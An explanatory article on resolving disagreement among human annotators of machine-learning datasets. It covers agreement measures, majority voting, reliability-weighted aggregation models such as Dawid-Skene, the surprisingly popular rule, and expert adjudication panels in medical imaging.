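# Resolving Disagreement Among Human Annotators Beyond Majority Voting

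## Why annotators disagree and how disagreement is measured

A labelled dataset pairs items with judgments about them, such as whether a comment is toxic, whether a photograph shows a bird, or which of two chatbot answers is better. The people who make these judgments are called annotators, or raters or graders in some studies. Developers of machine-learning systems train a model by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. They evaluate it by running it on new items and counting how often its output matches the reference label, which is the label the dataset treats as correct. When annotators give an item conflicting labels, someone has to decide what the reference label should be, or whether the item should have a single reference label at all.

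Bad decisions produce wrong labels, and well-known datasets contain many. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) collected estimates of the share of wrong labels: 5.8% in ImageNet (images), 6.1% in the test portion of CoNLL-2003 (names in text), 23.9% in TACRED (relations between people, places and organisations) and up to 30% in GoEmotions (emotions). A few percent hardly mattered when models made many more mistakes than that, but it matters now. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers the task of picking the dictionary sense that a word has in its sentence. The leading systems score within a point of one another on this task, so wrong reference labels can determine their ranking. Human experts corrected a test set of 4,917 items, changing 211 labels. On those items, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct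 answers and lost 5.

Label errors also spread, because dataset builders rarely revisit labels after release and copy them into later benchmarks, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) documents. A low score may therefore partly reflect faulty labels or grading. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed answers that had been marked wrong and asked whether the model had erred, the grader had failed to recognise a correct answer, or the problem or its reference solution was defective.

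The main reason to ask several people to label the same item is that a single label gives no indication of whether it is reliable. Comparing several labels catches careless mistakes, shows whether different people can follow the instructions in the same way, and reveals items on which more than one label is defensible. But each extra annotator costs as much as the first, so projects often measure agreement on a shared portion of the data and then, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes, give each annotator a separate part of the remainder. Projects that do this can't detect items in the remainder on which annotators would have disagreed.

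### Where disagreement comes from

Some disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. In natural language inference, the annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 such pairs and wrote a reason for every label. In one pair, the first sentence says that people made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia, and the second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One annotator sensibly chose contradiction, but also chose entailment because both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence describes anyone failing to understand, so this reason seems to belong to a different item.

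Unclear guidelines cause disagreement even between attentive annotators. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) includes a tutoring transcript in which two people marked student errors. The student answered 17u, but the correct answer was −17u. One annotator marked the student's answer, and the other marked the tutor's "Not quite" five seconds later. Both had noticed the same mistake, and a rule about which moment to mark would have prevented the disagreement.

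Missing expertise is harder to fix with a rule. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which surveys the labelling of toxic comments, describes crowdworkers outside the United States who register as American for better pay and then misunderstand American expressions.

Other items would divide competent, careful people however good the instructions were. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gives the example of someone who is asked whether everything is OK and replies "I'm just mad at my agent", which could mean either yes or no.

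Finally, annotators can understand an item in the same way and still judge it differently. Thomas and colleagues point out that one experienced teacher sees a tutor's hint as good support, while another sees it as giving away the answer. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite evidence that annotators' moral values influence what they find offensive more than their geographic or cultural background does. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that people comparing two chatbot answers often disagree about formatting, personal taste, and whether the chatbot should have refused the request.

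These sources of disagreement mix. Xu and Jurgens note that the same text can be unambiguous under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another. The remark about the agent, for example, is clear enough if the question is whether the speaker is angry. Zhang and colleagues propose imagining that the annotators had more context, time and expertise. Some disagreement would shrink, and they treat that part as unwanted noise and the rest as what a dataset of toxicity judgments ought to capture. This thought experiment is helpful, but few projects have the resources to run it, and Zhang and colleagues concede that separating the two kinds of disagreement is not straightforward.

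### Error and variation

Weber-Genzel and colleagues distinguish annotation errors from human label variation by the reasons behind the labels. An annotation error is a label that someone gave for an invalid reason, such as a slip or a misread instruction. Human label variation occurs when annotators give the same item different labels, each for a valid reason. The term "human label variation" comes from Plank, who preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all be valid.

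By this definition, a misclick is an error, and the two readings of the remark about the agent are variation. Disagreement that stems from the guidelines can be either. An annotator who misreads a clear instruction has made an error, but one who sensibly fills a gap in the instructions has a valid reason, even if a colleague fills it differently.

The definition depends on annotators' reasons, but most datasets contain only labels. In another pair from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, the first sentence puts the price of newspaper preprints at perhaps "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second claims that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. Entailment and contradiction each have one vote, so only the written reasons distinguish them. The annotator who chose entailment wrote "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", apparently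 having mistaken cents for dollars. The annotator who chose contradiction objected that the price in the text is 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That objection overlooks the words "as low as", but it is based on the text, and people can argue about whether it is good enough.

Adding more annotators would not show whether a minority label is a mistake or a valid reading. A misreading that many people make and a sound reading that few people notice can each collect 20% of the labels. Unanimous labels can also hide errors in reasoning, since two people can choose the same label and one of them may have a bad reason for it. Statistical models can estimate how much of the disagreement in a whole dataset follows stable patterns, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) does, but judging a particular label requires knowing the annotator's reason for it.

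The share of disagreement caused by error varies by task. For comparisons of chatbot answers, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. In data like this, an outvoted label is usually not a mistake.

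### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. It does not account for agreement by chance, which is more frequent when one label is common. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, illustrate this with a two-category task in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would match on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

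Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the annotators reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

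Suppose that two annotators, A and B, check 100 chatbot answers for dangerous content.

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| A: no | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 88 + 2 = 90 items, so raw agreement is 90%. Each chose "yes" 7% of the time and "no" 93% of the time. If they had labelled independently at those rates, both would have chosen "yes" on 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49% of items and "no" on 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.49%. Chance agreement is the sum, 86.98%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) = 0.0302 / 0.1302 ≈ 0.23. On a conventional scale that Thomas and colleagues quote, any kappa below 0.4 is poor. If the 90 agreements had been split evenly, 45 on "yes" and 45 on "no", chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

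The low figure reflects real disagreement about which answers are dangerous. At least one annotator suspected danger in 12 of the answers, but both did in only 2 of those. If the goal is to find dangerous answers, 90% overstates how well the annotators agree.

But kappa is also unstable when one label dominates. If A and B had agreed on "yes" for just two of the ten disputed answers, it would have doubled to 0.46. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on the extraction of legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a rating scale for the form of summaries on which scores matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Yet kappa was −0.11, because nearly all the ratings fell in one category. Part of the problem is that the formula for chance agreement assumes annotators label at their own usual rates, independently of one another and of the item. That poorly describes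 people who read each item and are unsure of a few.

It is sensible to publish both numbers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both for language models that grade answers for safety, where almost every label can be "no". In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) also asks for confidence intervals. The jump from 0.23 to 0.46 illustrates the need for them.

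Kappa in its original form compares two people who have both labelled every item. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). It divides the disagreement among annotators by the amount expected by chance, and subtracts the result from 1. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that on a rating scale a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. In Krippendorff's example, four people assign values from 1 to 5 to twelve items, with 7 of the 48 values missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as names for categories, so that every mismatch counts the same. It rises to 0.849 if they are treated as points on a scale, because most of the mismatches are between neighbouring values. For the 100 chatbot answers, alpha is about 0.24, almost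 the same as kappa.

Neither coefficient, in its usual form, can represent an annotator's view that two labels are both reasonable. *Multi-Label Agreement* observes that most of the common measures require exactly one choice per annotator. These measures can therefore count two annotators as disagreeing when both would have accepted either label.

A high coefficient shows that annotators apply a scheme consistently, but not that the scheme captures what it should. Artstein and Poesio note that two witnesses to the same event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Thomas and colleagues imagine annotators who label "student engagement" by looking for raised hands. They would agree nearly all the time but miss every student who was following quietly. James adds that tight deadlines may raise agreement because hurried people fall back on superficial judgments. In the extreme case, if A and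 B had answered "no" to all 100 items without reading them, raw agreement would have been 100%, but they would have missed every dangerous answer. Kappa would have been undefined, since it would have required dividing zero by zero. Low agreement may reflect real ambiguity rather than carelessness.

### Three questions for every procedure

A coefficient measures roughly how much annotators disagree, but it doesn't settle the disputed items. Klie and colleagues found that most projects settle them by majority vote, but there are several other ways, and the same three questions apply to each.

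The annotators who gave the labels, a colleague, or an outside expert may settle a disagreement, or a formula may compute a result from the labels.

Someone who resolves the disagreement over the newspaper item by looking only at its four labels cannot tell the misread price from the arguable objection. Reading the annotators' written reasons makes the difference clear, but may also lead that person to defer to the annotators' opinions.

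The output can be one label or several, but conventional scoring needs a single reference label. For the remark about the agent, this means recording "yes" or "no" and discarding the other answer, although a careful annotator could have given either.

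## Counting votes, equally or by annotator reliability

A majority vote gives each item the label that most annotators chose. It is the way to settle a disagreement that takes the least work, because the result is calculated from the existing labels and nobody has to look at the item again. It does not take the annotators' reasons into account. According to Klie and colleagues, projects usually handle ties by discarding the item or asking one more person, often an expert. Some projects require a larger majority, or even unanimity.

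Voting is also the method that dataset builders report most often. Klie and colleagues' 2024 survey covered 591 papers introducing text datasets, drawn from a catalogue as of November 2022. Roughly 200 of these datasets had several labels per item to merge. Of those, 34% used majority voting, and 14% had skilled annotators decide each item. Only two datasets, or 1%, used a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is. For another 46%, the method was unclear or not reported, so the true share of voting could be much higher. One team tried a statistical model and found that plain voting gave better results.

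### When the majority is right

Voting assumes that each annotator is right more often than not and that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose three annotators choose between two labels, and each is right on 80% of items. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such annotators, the majority is right on 94.2%.

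If each annotator is right on 40% of items, the same sum gives 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2%, and adding two more annotators lowers the majority's accuracy to 31.7%. Annotators don't need to be as accurate when there are more labels to choose from. On a task with ten labels, annotators who are right 40% of the time will usually choose the correct label by vote if their mistakes are spread across the other nine.

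Shared mistakes harm a majority vote more than frequent ones do. If all annotators make the same mistake on 10% of items, the majority can't be more than 90% accurate, however many annotators vote. Letting annotators talk to each other can make this worse, because social influence strengthens correlated errors, according to research reviewed in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026). In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) had eleven language models vote on the categories of texts. They recommend choosing models from different developers because language models can share mistakes too.

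Majority voting can be unreliable for rare labels even when both assumptions hold. Suppose 70 of 1,000 chatbot answers are dangerous, and three annotators are each right 80% of the time on both dangerous and harmless answers. Exactly two annotators will vote "dangerous" on about 27 of the dangerous answers, but also on about 89 of the 930 harmless ones. A two-to-one vote for "dangerous" is therefore right only 23% of the time.

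Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* that, with two labels and equally reliable annotators, no method can make fewer errors than majority voting as long as the rarer label's share of the items is larger than the annotators' error rate. Here the share is 7%, below the 20% error rate, so a method that minimised errors would record "dangerous" only when all three annotators agreed. But minimising errors treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad, and a safety team may consider a missed danger worse.

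### Weighting votes by reliability

Now suppose that one annotator is right on 95% of items and the other two on 60%. The majority is right in three situations:

- All three are right: 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 34.2%.
- The expert and one other are right: 0.95 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 45.6%.
- Only the two weaker annotators are right: 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.8%.

The total is 81.6%, which is well below the expert's own 95%. Paying for two extra annotators has made the labels worse.

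The remedy is to give better annotators more weight, and probability theory can be used to calculate how much. Suppose that the two labels are equally common, and that the expert says "yes" on an item while the other two say "no". If the true label is "yes", the chance of these votes is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If it is "no", the chance is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. "Yes" is therefore about 8.4 times as likely as "no", which gives it a probability of 89%.

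In that ratio, each annotator with accuracy p contributes a factor of p / (1 − p), which multiplies the odds of the label they chose. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each vote gets this weight:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The expert's weight is log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. The other two annotators each have a weight of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, or 0.81 together, so the weighted vote always follows the expert and is right on 95% of items. Eight of the weaker annotators would have to vote the other way to outweigh the expert. An annotator who is right 50% of the time gets zero weight, and one who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so a "no" from that person counts as evidence for "yes". If one label is more common than the other, the sum also includes the log of the ratio between their frequencies. Purificato and colleagues trace this rule to work by Nitzan and Paroush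 in 1981.

Nobody knows the annotators' accuracies in advance. A project can estimate them by mixing in items with known answers and counting each annotator's mistakes, but someone has to establish those answers first.

### Estimating reliability from the labels alone

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate annotators' error rates without known answers. They were addressing errors in patient records, where the patient's true response may not be available. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) points out that their model combines votes with the same formula as the optimal rule and differs only in how it obtains the error rates.

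The model describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table showing how likely the annotator is to choose each label for each possible true label. The method starts with a guess at the true labels and uses it to estimate the matrices by counting each annotator's choices. It then applies the weighting rule with these matrices to update the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

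Suppose that annotators A, B and C check 24 chatbot answers for dangerous content.

| Number of answers | A | B | C | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | no | no | no |

*Step 1: guess the labels.* The majority vote makes 10 answers dangerous and 14 harmless.

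*Step 2: estimate the confusion matrices.* Treating that guess as the truth, count how often each annotator said "yes".

| | "Yes" on dangerous answers | "Yes" on harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 0 of 14 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 6 of 14 |
| C | 10 of 10 | 6 of 14 |

*Step 3: estimate the labels again.* Take the two answers on which A said "no" and the others said "yes". For each possible true label, multiply its frequency by the probability of each annotator's vote:

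- Dangerous: 10/24 × 2/10 × 1 × 1 = 0.083
- Harmless: 14/24 × 1 × 6/14 × 6/14 = 0.107

Dividing by the total, the chance that such an answer is harmless is 0.107 / 0.190 = 56%. The other rows keep their labels.

*Step 4: repeat.* Each of the two answers now counts as 0.56 of a harmless answer and 0.44 of a dangerous one. With these fractions, A's detection rate for dangerous answers rises from 80% to 90%, and B and C's false-alarm rate rises from 43% to 47%. With each repeat, the chance that the two answers are harmless rises, first to 79%, then 90%, then 95%, and it approaches 100%.

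The model overturned the majority because B and C raised so many false alarms. If the two answers were dangerous, B and C would each have raised six false alarms among the 14 harmless answers without ever flagging the same one, when two or three overlaps would be expected by chance. But this reasoning assumes that the annotators err independently. A might lack the expertise to notice two subtle dangers, in which case the labels, and therefore the model's output, would be the same.

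A confusion matrix records more about an annotator than a single accuracy figure. *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which annotators label texts as positive, negative or neutral. An expert says "positive", while a random clicker and an annotator who calls half of all positive texts negative both say "negative". Majority voting picks "negative", but the confusion-matrix model gives "positive" a 93% chance. The clicker's vote has no effect because the clicker is equally likely to say "negative" whatever the true label is.

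Annotators can be much more accurate on one label than on the other. *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2023) compared each annotator's accuracy on the two labels in seven crowdsourced datasets. The median gap was 41 percentage points for spotting a kind of bird in photographs and 38 for the sentiment of tweets, but only 6.5 for sentences from film reviews.

Burrell and Schoenebeck also found that items within one category often differ in difficulty, which the Dawid-Skene model ignores. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), addressed this with a model called GLAD. It gives each annotator an ability and each item what amounts to an easiness, which is always positive:

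probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

An annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with easiness 1, but only 55% of the time on one with easiness 0.1. In this model, the log-odds weight of a vote is ability × easiness. Easiness affects the probability the model assigns to the winning label, and how much a mistake on that item lowers the estimate of an annotator's ability. Since it is the same for every vote on an item, it can't change which of two equally common labels wins once the abilities are fixed.

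MACE, which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, is designed to identify annotators who don't try. It assumes that an annotator either gives the correct label or "spams", picking a label out of habit without regard to the item, and it estimates how often each annotator spams. Klie and colleagues found one dataset whose builders used MACE, and they used it only to remove spammers.

### How much the models gain over a plain vote

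*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, compares voting and the three models on six datasets for which experts had confirmed the answers. The scores below are F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels and has a maximum of 100. The datasets are ordered by how widely the annotators' accuracy varied.

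| Dataset | Spread of annotator accuracy (points) | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | ±24 | 4.2 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| Film-review sentiment | ±17 | 5.6 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Look-alike animals | ±15 | 5.0 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| Textual entailment | ±12 | 10.0 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Everyday images (CIFAR10N) | ±6 | 3.0 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
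| Everyday images (CIFAR10H) | ±6 | 51.4 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |

The models help where annotators differ a lot in accuracy and do little or nothing where they are about equally accurate. On the entailment data, the gains are within sampling error. Six datasets are too few to establish a rule, and CIFAR10H leaves almost no room for improvement, but the pattern fits the theory, because equally accurate annotators get equal weights, which makes the weighted vote the same as a majority vote.

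The best model also seems to depend on how many labels each annotator has supplied. For ten music genres, Dawid-Skene has to estimate 90 numbers in each annotator's confusion matrix, but the music annotators supplied only 67 labels each on average, and it came last of the three models. The animal annotators supplied about 2,600 labels each, enough to learn which species each person confuses, and Dawid-Skene came first.

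Older work also supports voting. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite a 2019 study by Li and colleagues, which found that many sophisticated methods did no better than a majority vote on datasets with about five or more labels per item. The film-review and animal results above show that this isn't always true. In the data Burrell and Schoenebeck analyzed themselves, exceptionally reliable experts played no significant part, which may help explain why voting holds up. The example of one annotator at 95% alongside two at 60% may therefore not be typical.

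Purificato and colleagues recently reported that Dawid-Skene, GLAD and MACE were right on only about 50% of film-review sentences, no better than chance, against 89% for the majority vote. Wullschleger and colleagues obtained scores of about 92 from all three models on what appears to be the same data. The low scores therefore more likely reflect a problem in running the models than a weakness in the models, and the result is probably not strong support for voting.

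Better labels don't always produce a better classifier. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tests two kinds of classifier trained on labels from simulated annotators. Replacing majority voting with Dawid-Skene raised one kind's F1 score by 1.2 to 1.8 points and changed the other's by less than one point. The choice of formula may therefore matter little for training data. It matters more for test data, because leading models' scores can differ by less than a point.

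Running one of these models adds almost no expense once the labels exist, but the project must have recorded who gave each label. Klie and colleagues recommend publishing the individual labels along with the merged ones, which lets others apply a different formula later. Zhao advises always reporting the majority vote for comparison.

### The surprisingly popular answer

All of these methods treat agreement among competent annotators as evidence of truth. In 2017 Prelec and colleagues proposed a rule that can select a minority's answer even when nobody knows who the competent annotators are. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

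Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because that city is large and famous. Suppose that 65% of people answer "yes" and predict on average that 80% will agree with them. The 35% who answer "no" know that the mistake is common, so they predict 70% "yes". The average prediction is 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70% = 76.5% "yes". The actual share is lower, at 65%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer and wins.

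The rule works here because people who know the right answer also know about the wrong one, while people who hold the misconception have no reason to expect disagreement. It requires a second answer from every annotator and enough annotators to make the percentages reliable. With the usual three annotators, one vote moves the actual share by 33 percentage points.

The surprisingly popular rule does not carry over easily to language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) replaces the stated predictions of others' answers with statistical ones, calculated from how one model's answers relate to another's. Under the paper's assumptions, the rule is right less often on average than a plain majority vote.

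### A shared misconception and an item with two valid labels

In the item about newspaper preprints, the text gives a price of 5 or 6 cents and the claim says $5. Suppose seven of ten annotators misread cents as dollars and choose entailment, while three read the price correctly and reject entailment. A majority vote then gives the wrong label. Weighting votes by reliability helps only if the seven are also less accurate on other items, and careful people can make the same mistake. If everyone is normally right 80% of the time, the Dawid-Skene model treats the seven judgments as independent and puts the odds in favour of entailment at 4⁴, or 256 to 1. It also lowers its reliability estimates for the three who were right.

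GLAD may estimate that the item is difficult and give its answer a lower probability, but if the ten annotators are equally able, it will also choose entailment. MACE has no basis for treating the seven as spammers, since they answer well on other items.

The surprisingly popular rule could select the correct answer here, but only if the three careful readers expect others to misread the price. Suppose the seven others predict that 90% of people will choose entailment. If the three expect half of the annotators to choose it, the average prediction is 78%, which is above the actual 70%, so the rule selects the minority's answer. If they assume that others noticed the word "cents" and predict only 10%, the average falls to 66% and the rule selects the wrong answer. The three may well make this second prediction, because people know that others get Philadelphia wrong but may not realize that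 a price is easy to misread.

The reply "I'm just mad at my agent" presents a different problem, because both "yes" and "no" are valid answers to whether everything is OK. If ten annotators split six to four for "no", a majority vote records "no" and drops the other reading. The Dawid-Skene model returns a probability, which is 94% for "no" if annotators are right 80% of the time. If twenty annotators split twelve to eight, the probability rises to 99.6%, although opinion is still divided 60 to 40, because the model assumes that one label is true and the other is a mistake. Zhao suggests training classifiers on these probabilities so that they learn which items are ambiguous, but on an item like this one the probabilities would hide most of the ambiguity.

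The annotators in the minority also lose influence on other items. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that estimates of ability may be biased against people who hold valid minority views. If four annotators regularly find remarks offensive that the other six accept, a reliability model may rate the four as poor annotators and discount their labels throughout the dataset. GLAD would probably rate the remark about the agent as difficult, which is a useful warning, but it cannot distinguish a hard question with one answer from a question with two. The surprisingly popular rule favours whichever answer people underestimated. If everyone predicted a split of 70 to 30 for "no", "yes" would win with 40% of the votes, but this would not make it more correct.

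*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of thinking about a vote on labels. One assumes there is a true label that annotators detect imperfectly, so the best formula for combining their votes depends on what kinds of errors they make. The other treats annotators as voters with legitimate differences, so those who are outvoted have not made a mistake.

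## Adjudication by a third person or an expert panel

In adjudication, a third person or a panel looks at the item together with its conflicting labels and decides what the dataset should record. A formula uses only the labels. An adjudicator who reread the item about newspaper preprints would probably notice the word "cents", even if seven of ten annotators had missed it. Klie and colleagues use "adjudication" more broadly, for every way of arriving at a single label, including voting.

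Adjudication has two main designs. In one, two annotators label each item independently, and a third person, usually more senior, decides the items they disagree on. In the other, three or more experts label each item independently and then discuss the disputed ones until they agree. Projects can also combine the two. In the protocol for a study of fracture detection, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, two radiologists label 500 X-rays and a senior colleague settles their disagreements. If serious discrepancies remain, all three meet with the research team.

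The amount of work adjudication takes depends mainly on how many items are in dispute. In *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (Aubreville, Bertram and colleagues, 2020), two pathologists judged whether cells in dog tumours were dividing. They disagreed on 1,268 of 39,868 cells, or 3%. They settled these by discussion for the first set of labels, and a third pathologist later decided them for the second. A detector's average F1 score was 79.0 with the first set and 79.1 with the second. When so few labels are in dispute, how they are settled hardly affects the score.

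The cells had only two possible labels, so the third pathologist always sided with one of the first two. When there are more than two labels, the project's organizers also have to decide whether the adjudicator may choose one that neither annotator gave.

### What the adjudicator sees

An adjudicator may see only the conflicting labels, or also the annotators' reasons and names. Showing names can bias the decision. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, recorded three technologists meeting to settle disputes about sleep stages. The discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant member, or the one who seemed most expert. The researchers therefore built an online system that hid names and backgrounds and asked for reasons tied to specific rules in the guidelines. They also noticed that some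 disputes ended without argument once someone adjusted how the screen displayed the recording.

Reasons can sway an adjudicator too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people checked labels for hallucinations, which are statements that a source text does not support. They saw the original label and the reasons that two language models gave for theirs. If the two people still disagreed after discussion, a vote decided among five labels: the original, the two models' and their own two. Their opposing votes usually cancel out, so the models decide the label whenever they agree with each other. This is a flaw, because it leaves the hardest items to the models whose reasoning the people were supposed to check.

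### Majority vote and consensus in eye disease

The best-known comparison of voting with a panel concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retinal specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs. They then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly online and partly in live sessions, until all three agreed.

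The consensus grade differed from the majority of the specialists' first grades on 113 (6%) of the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade. It was more severe on 97 of these and less severe on 16. By consensus, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Individual specialists had first identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of these cases, compared with 88.1% by majority vote. Of the 25 cases missed by majority vote, 22 had a majority grade of no disease.

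Three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193. A retinal specialist then assigned a likely reason to each difference. The most common were:

- **Missed microaneurysms (69 photographs).** These are tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels.
- **Artifacts (39 photographs).** Dust or a flaw in the lens can look like disease, and in 33 of these cases the majority's grade was too severe.
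- **Microaneurysm or haemorrhage (30 photographs).** When there are no other signs, this distinction separates mild disease from moderate.

Discussion is well suited to cases where graders overlook a spot or mistake a speck of dust for a lesion, because one person can point out the error to the others. Adding voters may not help much with artifacts such as dust, because the same flaw can mislead many graders.

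Not every change corrected a mistake. The scale was ambiguous in places, for example between moderate and severe disease, and the specialists agreed on more precise definitions as they went along. They said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. Some of the grades that the panel overturned were probably defensible under the ordinary definitions.

The comparison also used the consensus as the reference standard, so it could not detect errors in the consensus. The same specialists had cast the votes and produced the consensus, and they had reviewed only the photographs on which they disagreed. If all three missed a lesion, the photograph remained in the data as healthy, and the majority vote counted as correct. The 88.1% therefore measures how closely the majority vote matched the consensus, but not how often either was right.

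Krause and colleagues also used adjudication to improve a model that grades photographs. Adjudicating all 1.67 million training photographs would have cost too much, so they trained on existing grades and adjudicated a separate set of 3,737 (0.22% of the size of the training set), which they used to choose settings such as image resolution and network design. The model's AUC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 to 0.986. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased photograph higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The new model also had more training data and a newer design, so the improvement was not due to the adjudicated set alone.

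Adjudicated labels made improvements easier to see. For mild or worse disease, raising the image resolution improved AUC by only about 1% when measured against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated consensus. A microaneurysm can occupy less than one pixel at the lower resolution and about seven at the higher one. The higher-resolution model was probably finding lesions that the majority had missed, and these would be counted as false alarms under the majority labels. Developers who tested only against the majority vote might have concluded that resolution hardly mattered.

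### Whether a second panel would agree

A panel's consensus is more convincing if an independent panel reaches the same one. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two panels of three radiologists each examine 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. Panel members first worked alone, then exchanged labels and comments anonymously online for up to two rounds. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the two panels. "Any reader" means recording a finding if at least one of a panel's three radiologists reported it.

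| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Majority voting improved on single readers for every finding. Discussion added a substantial gain only for fractures and fluid in the lungs. Fractures are easy to overlook but hard to deny once a colleague points them out, so the panels almost always accepted them. Recording a fracture whenever any reader reported one worked just as well and required no discussion. Fluid in the lungs is a matter of degree, and the radiologists had to decide how much counted.

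Two rounds resolved 88% of disagreements within a panel, but one panel's consensus could still differ from another's. The second panel reported considerably more of every finding except fractures. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, the two panels discussed the same X-ray and reached opposite conclusions.

*Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared five panels of three specialists, who adjudicated the same 499 photographs for diabetic retinopathy. One panel met in person. In the other four, the specialists took turns reviewing each disputed photograph online, at times that suited them, until they agreed. The online panels' grades matched those of the in-person panel with kappas between 0.92 and 0.96.

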